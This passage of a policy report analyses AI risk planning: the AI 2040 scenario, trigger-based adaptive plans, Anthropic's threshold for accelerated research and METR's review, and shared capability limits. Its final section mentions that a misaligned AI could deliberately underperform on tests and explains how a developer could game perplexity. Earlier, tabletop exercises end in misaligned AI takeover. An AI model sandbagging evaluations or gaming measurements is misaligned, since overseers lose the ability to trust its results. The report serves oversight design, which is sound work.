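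A good story is a minimum requirement. The AI Futures Project compares it to the blueprint a building firm submits with its bid, which shows that the firm has a workable plan but doesn't entitle it to the contract.

### AI 2040

The AI Futures Project published the finished scenario, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. It recommends Plan A, in which the United States and China slow AI development so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the scenario assumes the US government makes good choices, while every other country follows its own interests. The scenario therefore covers whether China would accept the deal and whether either country could cheat, but not whether the United States would choose the plan.

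In the story, the two governments trace 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips and move them to data centres that both can inspect. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project using the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to start runaway AI improvement. The plan is to solve alignment within about that time, with help from AI systems at the level of top human experts.

The group has also run about 100 tabletop exercises, as Daniel Kokotajlo explains in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. About ten began with both governments interested in a deal like Plan A. These went much better on average than the others, but some ended badly. In roughly two of them, the players restricted computing power without making AI research public. Alignment research made little progress, a new US government lifted the restrictions, and misaligned AI took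 over. In another, people kept control of AI, but the US president used it to become a dictator.

These failures are useful because they depend on elections and ambition, which a model of computing power would probably leave out. But ten games are too few to estimate how often the plan works, and all ten skipped the step of getting the two governments interested. The scenario's authors give Plan A or something like it a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15 per cent even then. The chance that a deal happens and avoids catastrophe is therefore

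0.05 × 0.85 ≈ 4 per cent to 0.20 × 0.85 = 17 per cent

A government that prepares for Plan A should therefore favour steps that also help if there is no deal. Kokotajlo would now change the story so that the United States regulates its own companies first, partly because this would help immediately.

### One path or thousands

A story shows only one value for each uncertainty. Suppose a secret project with 1.5 per cent of all chips needs 12 years, and that the time falls in proportion as the number of chips rises. With 3 per cent of the chips it needs six years. If better algorithms halve the work, it needs six years with 1.5 per cent and three years with 3 per cent. A plan that takes ten years is safe in only one of these four cases. To be safe, it needs the hidden share to stay below

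12 × 1.5 / 10 = 1.8 per cent

or below 0.9 per cent with the better algorithms. These numbers are invented, but Kokotajlo does expect a secret project to take much of its progress from the public ones. A simulation could vary both quantities, along with the length of the plan, and map where it stops being safe.

Vivid detail can also make a story seem more likely than it is, because people tend to overrate the chance of events they can easily picture. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this and says relying too much on one scenario may be the greatest risk of its method. It recommends policies that would also work in many other futures. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, defends the scenario's unlikely events by arguing that a future without any would be even less likely. That is true, but it doesn't make these particular events a good basis for policy.

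Stories written by AI have the same problem. *Agentic World Analysis (AWA)* (2026) warns readers not to mistake a coherent story for a reliable prediction. One of its simulations assumed that a groundwater clean-up worked 40 per cent better than in official models. A branch that the simulation did not follow, in which government collapsed, would have been just as coherent.

Analysts can alternate between stories and simulations. Writing a story helps them notice what a model has to include, such as technology for checking an agreement. The simulation then shows the conditions in which the policy fails, and a new story set in those conditions can show why. For the regulator who tests AI every three months, that story would begin with only three months' warning. Its writer would soon have to decide who can order a company to stop using an AI system it has never released.

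## Can plans that change with the evidence replace agreement about the future?

Under an adaptive plan, the people involved choose a first step that is acceptable in every scenario, decide what to measure, and fix a trigger, which is a measurement that sets off the next step. They prepare that next step in advance so that it can begin at once, because a regulator that learns of a danger three months before it arrives has no time to write rules. They can disagree about which future is coming as long as they agree on what would count as a sign of each one.

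Flood planners call a plan that changes with the evidence an adaptive pathway. Suppose a town's sea wall will fail once the sea has risen by 100 centimetres, a new barrier takes 20 years to build, and the sea rises by at most one centimetre a year. For now, the town only has to keep the barrier's site free. It starts building when the sea has risen by 80 centimetres, whenever that happens. Residents who expect fast warming and residents who expect hardly any can both vote for this plan.

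### One plan for people with different forecasts

Ada, Ben and Cleo, the invented forecasters from earlier sections, each wanted their government to do something different: let AI development continue, prepare safeguards, or pause. The government could also prepare now and pause only if a trigger signals recursive self-improvement. If the trigger is always right and fires in time, this plan has the same loss as preparing in a stall (5) or under steady gains (12), and the same loss as pausing under self-improvement (40). The table shows each forecaster's expected loss.

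| | Ada | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite among the three original options | 3.9 | 20.2 | 36.0 |
| Prepare, then pause on a perfect trigger | 7.4 | 16.2 | 28.5 |
| The same, with a trigger that is wrong 20 per cent of the time | 12.0 | 20.2 | 32.4 |

With a perfect trigger, Ben and Cleo both prefer this plan to their old favourites. Ada still prefers to continue, but she thinks the plan is only 3.5 worse because she hardly expects the trigger to fire.

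If the trigger is wrong a fifth of the time in every scenario, however, the plan is no better for Ben than simply preparing. Ada considers it 8.1 worse than continuing, because she expects nearly every alarm to be false. People who disagree about the future can therefore accept the same plan, but only if they trust the measurement that triggers it.

### How early a trigger has to fire

The lead time is how long a response takes, from the trigger to working safeguards. AI capabilities have tended to grow by doubling, so the trigger has to be a fraction of the dangerous level:

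trigger = dangerous level × 2^(−lead time / doubling time)

Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that time horizons on METR's tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, roughly half the seven months that METR had found in 2025. If the response takes six months, the two doubling times give

2^(−6/3.6) ≈ 0.31 and 2^(−6/7) ≈ 0.55

The trigger therefore has to fire at about a third of the dangerous level with the faster growth and a little over half with the slower. If the danger begins at a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, the triggers are 53 and 92 hours. Public models have reached up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks, so at the faster rate they would reach 53 hours in about three and a half months.

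Suppose the planners assume a doubling time of seven months and the true one is 3.6. The trigger fires at 55 per cent of the dangerous level, and AI reaches that level 3.1 months later. The safeguards arrive 2.9 months late, when AI is at 1.75 times the dangerous level. If the planners instead assume 3.6 months and the true doubling time is seven, the safeguards are ready 5.7 months early. Unless early safeguards are very expensive, planners should use a doubling time near the short end of the plausible range.

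Errors in the measured level of the time horizon can also reduce warning time. If the true horizon were 2.3 times the measured one, which is possible given the uncertainty in METR's human timings, planners would lose 4.3 of the six months of warning they need.

Detection also takes time. A regulator that tests every three months may notice a crossing three months late, and METR's recent study of Anthropic took 11 weeks. Adding the six-month response gives a lead time of about 11.5 months, which lowers the trigger to 11 per cent of the dangerous level. If a government considered a one-month horizon dangerous, its trigger would be 18 hours. Public models have already passed that level, so a government working at this speed would have to start now.

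The formula assumes a constant doubling time, but AI that speeds up AI research could change that time. If the first doubling took 3.6 months and each later one took 20 per cent less time than the one before, those 11.5 months would shrink to 9.1. Davidson (*Updates from METR report*, 2026) thinks the recent acceleration at Anthropic is strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. Extra research labour has roughly doubled the pace, and a shortage of computing power for experiments has not yet limited it, but Davidson thinks one still could.

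### Choosing tripwires

A trigger for AI is usually an ability. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, calls such abilities tripwires and describes commitments built around them: if an AI system has ability X, its developer must have safeguards Y in place, and must delay the system if necessary. Karnofsky offers six candidates:

- helping a non-expert make and release a chemical or biological weapon
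- helping a state with moderate resources deploy far more damaging weapons of this kind
- making professional persuasion much more effective for its cost
- greatly strengthening the cyber operations of such a state
- finding or exploiting valuable software flaws much faster
- automating or dramatically accelerating AI research

A tripwire is useful only if the safeguard it triggers is hard to build, because developers can introduce a quick, cheap safeguard as soon as the risk seems at all plausible. The possible damage also has to justify the safeguard's cost, so Karnofsky looks for threats with, for example, a non-trivial chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage.

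Most tests are far easier than the dangerous task. It is reassuring when an AI system fails an easy test, but a system that passes may or may not be dangerous. Karnofsky therefore wants developers to design "limit evals", the hardest tests anyone could run in practice. In one, the AI would guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a weapon of mass destruction. A system that passed might still be unable to help with a real attack, but the developer would have no harder test to check this. Karnofsky argues that the developer should then assume a strong possibility that the system could help, and act accordingly.

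This default matters as much as the test, because it determines in advance who bears the burden of uncertainty. The fullest public trial of a tripwire so far concerns the last item on Karnofsky's list, and much of the dispute over that trial has been about this burden.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research, in the version that took effect in July 2026. The threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects capability progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and it is plausible that the cause is AI automating the research rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

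Anthropic's earlier evidence on automated research was weak. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk was very low, partly citing a staff survey. In a review that May, METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small, that the answer options were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR also pointed out that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating it fully. It agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but because of later evidence, and it asked for measurements that would give earlier warning.

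The August 2026 Risk Report said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". SiliconANGLE noted that Anthropic was less confident than before that it was still below the threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report, which METR read and which gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

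### What METR found in 11 weeks

From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased systems, records of their training and interviews with about 15 employees. Brinsa adds that METR neither requested nor received access to the systems themselves. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR accepts no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their systems.

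METR's estimate of a doubled pace applies to tasks with clear instructions. The other estimates in the table vary widely. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports the figures from METR's alternative analyses. The estimate from the system card, the document a company publishes about a new AI system, comes from *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

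| Source of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks earlier | At least 1.5 times |
| METR, overall | About 2 times (1.3 to 3) |
| METR, depending on how it analyses the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, including other companies' models | 1.4 times |

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when internal systems are included.

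Anthropic's redactions keep outsiders from checking most of this. According to METR, the company described them as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That worry is legitimate, especially for a company that wants AI development to slow down, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. METR's companion review of the August report, published the same day, found it plausible that Anthropic's July systems had already crossed the threshold.

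### Had Anthropic already crossed the line?

Anthropic told investors, in the filing for its public share offering, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study and saw only the redacted report, argues that Anthropic had already met it. Cotra compares METR's central estimate of about two, mostly due to AI, with the threshold's two conditions. The policy also counts a pace that Anthropic only expects, so the difference between "imminently" and "already" may be small.

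Cotra adds that a doubled pace implies a much larger effect on researchers. Capability depends on computing power and algorithms, so if computing power grows as before, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra estimates two to three times as fast. The growth rates in Google DeepMind's simple model from the start of this report give a similar figure of 3.2 times.

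Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress in algorithms rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to speed up by the square of the desired increase:

2² = 4 and 3² = 9

Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's rough guess for the present speed-up is tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold. Both numbers are uncertain. Kwa (2026), also of METR, used the amount of code Anthropic's staff produce to infer only that researchers had become more than twice as productive, and some colleagues disputed even that.

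If Cotra's reasoning is roughly right, the overall pace of progress is a late signal. Suppose AI doubles researchers' productivity. If labour and experiments contribute equally, algorithms improve 1.4 times as fast, and in the DeepMind model the overall pace rises by only 19 per cent. That would be very hard to detect with estimates as uncertain as METR's. By the time the overall pace has doubled, researchers may be working several times as fast as before. A trigger based on their productivity could fire much earlier, but it would depend on surveys and counts of code, which are even easier to dispute.

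### When the measurement is in dispute

Whether progress meets Anthropic's numerical threshold can depend on several choices, including the baseline. If progress is now twice the average of the previous period, but the fastest sustained stretch before AI contributed much was 20 per cent faster than that average, the true ratio is 2/1.2 ≈ 1.7. If instead AI had already sped up progress in the baseline period by 10 per cent, the ratio is 2 × 1.1 = 2.2.

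The condition about causes is also open to interpretation. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone has raised it to 1.8 times its earlier level. Anthropic would then be below the threshold if AI must explain the whole doubling, but would have reached it if AI need only be the main cause.

The most important part of a trigger is how it handles uncertainty. METR's plausible range runs from 1.3 to 3, with a central estimate of almost exactly two. A trigger that fires when the top of the range reaches two has already fired, while one that waits for the bottom to reach two is still some way off. A trigger based on the central estimate is borderline. Each of these rules is defensible, but people who choose between them after seeing the result will be tempted to pick the one that suits them.

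A better trigger would therefore specify the baseline, the method of analysis and the treatment of uncertainty, and would name someone other than the company to do the calculation. The top of the range is the natural choice for an early warning as long as the next step costs little, but companies will insist on stronger evidence before a pause that costs billions. Planners can use the top of the range to trigger more tests and stronger security, and the central estimate to trigger a slowdown.

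### What happens after the line

Crossing the threshold does not automatically trigger a pause. Anthropic still makes any slowdown depend on its rivals. Tom's Hardware reported its reasoning, which is that a halt by one company would only change who leads. METR calls the threshold an early warning, so a system can cross it while its catastrophic risk is still low.

Crossing the line mainly affects the company's safety argument. While Anthropic is below it, the company can support a low rating partly by showing that AI has not yet accelerated research very much. Once Anthropic crosses the line, it can no longer argue this and has to show that its safeguards are good enough for rapid progress. This commitment is weaker than Karnofsky's formula, which requires delay when safeguards are missing.

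Anthropic's chief executive now wants governments to add their own obligations. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control over the pace of frontier AI. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic has begun working with some. They could address part of the measurement problem because they would see evidence the company won't publish. Amodei still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

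### Limits that rivals could share

OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree on shared limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026). The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. This is an adaptive pathway that doesn't require anyone to know when superintelligence might arrive, because development stops by default and continues only with evidence of safety.

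The companies would need a common yardstick, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next,

perplexity = e^(−average of log p)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight words. Better models have lower perplexity. The measure is easy to compute and needs no human graders, and models don't reach the best possible score as quickly as they do on most tests.

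Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own perplexity figures four days later and offered to collaborate. But in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he argues that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and learns from whether it succeeds, which can make it a much better programmer or hacker without making it better at predicting text.

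A developer could game the measure without much difficulty by halving the probability that the tested version gives to every correct word and spreading the difference over wrong words. The perplexity in the example would double to 16, although the underlying system would be as capable as before. Kaplan's objections are convincing against using perplexity as the only measure, but not against the idea of rising limits. Companies could combine perplexity with tests of long tasks and of how much AI speeds up their research.

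### A registry of responses

Companies could also coordinate without a common limit by filing their planned responses to scenarios in the public registry that Mengesha proposes. An independent panel with rotating members would choose the scenarios. The scenarios could be public while the plans stayed confidential, and organisations with good plans might get access to public computing power or government contracts.

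Mengesha supports the idea with experiments in which groups pay to prevent a climate disaster. When the players don't know how much warming triggers the disaster, they stop contributing because they expect others to do the same, even if they understand the stakes and would prefer to cooperate. A registry would show each company what its rivals intend to do at a known measurement, even though nobody knows where the danger begins. It could also have exposed a problem with Anthropic's threshold early on, because a cloud provider or government agency planning around the threshold would have had to ask who decides whether the pace has doubled.

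Supporters of *AI as Normal Technology* have reasons to support plans that change with the evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor favour early-warning systems and, like their rivals, think rapid AI improvement is dangerous if it happens in secret. An early-warning system is useful even to people who expect it never to be triggered, provided that a false alarm doesn't lead to the restrictions they oppose.

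However, they would probably want different measurements. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes new METR tests that require judgement, a kind of test Kapoor welcomed. When AI models designed tests for other AI systems, METR's staff found none of those designs useful. A trigger based only on time horizons could fire because AI had become excellent at tasks with checkable answers, even if people still had to choose every research direction.

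Mengesha also wants triggers that measure effects on society. These are essential for a future in which hospitals and banks gradually hand over decisions to AI, because no test of a new model would detect that change. For example, a health ministry could insert known errors into the AI's reports on medical scans and record the share that doctors catch. If the share fell below 90 per cent, hospitals would have to return some of the work to doctors until it recovered.

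### Jumps, gaming and pressure to move the line

AI capability could jump past a trigger between two tests. Planners can allow for a jump of limited size by lowering the trigger. If the next system may be up to four times as capable as the last one tested, they have to divide the trigger by four, which lowers the earlier trigger of 31 per cent to 8 per cent. They can also test each step of a dangerous task separately, in addition to the whole task. Neither measure helps against a jump of unknown size, so developers need to have safeguards ready for one before they train the system.

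Gaming is a more familiar problem. A company can train its models on a known test or choose a favourable analysis, and a misaligned AI could deliberately do badly. Using several measurements makes all of this harder. Suppose each of three measurements is wrong 20 per cent of the time and their errors are independent. If the trigger fires when at least two of them show danger, it is wrong

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ ≈ 10 per cent

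of the time. Ben's expected loss from preparing and then pausing on the trigger falls from 20.2 to 18.3, so the plan is worth having again. Firing whenever any one measurement shows danger would miss it less than 1 per cent of the time, but would give a false alarm in about half of all harmless cases. The errors of real measurements are seldom independent, so the true improvement would be smaller. Three benchmarks of programming could easily all be wrong together.

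Competition may do more damage than either problem. Mengesha expects companies to want room to negotiate with regulators and respond to rivals, and a false alarm gives them a reason to demand a looser trigger. Some policies already leave room to respond to rivals. Mengesha notes that Anthropic can lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. This avoids penalizing the more careful company, but it also lets the least careful one set the standard for everybody.

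Yet a trigger that nobody can change would be a mistake too. Anthropic updated its threshold for automated research before the August report, and METR's criticism in May shows that the company's approach had needed work. Planners can't foresee every improvement in measurement, but they can agree on how to change a trigger. For example, a company could tighten a trigger immediately but would have to announce any loosening one lead time in advance and get an outside evaluator's approval. With a six-month lead time, a company that found in November that it was slightly over the trigger could not loosen it before May.
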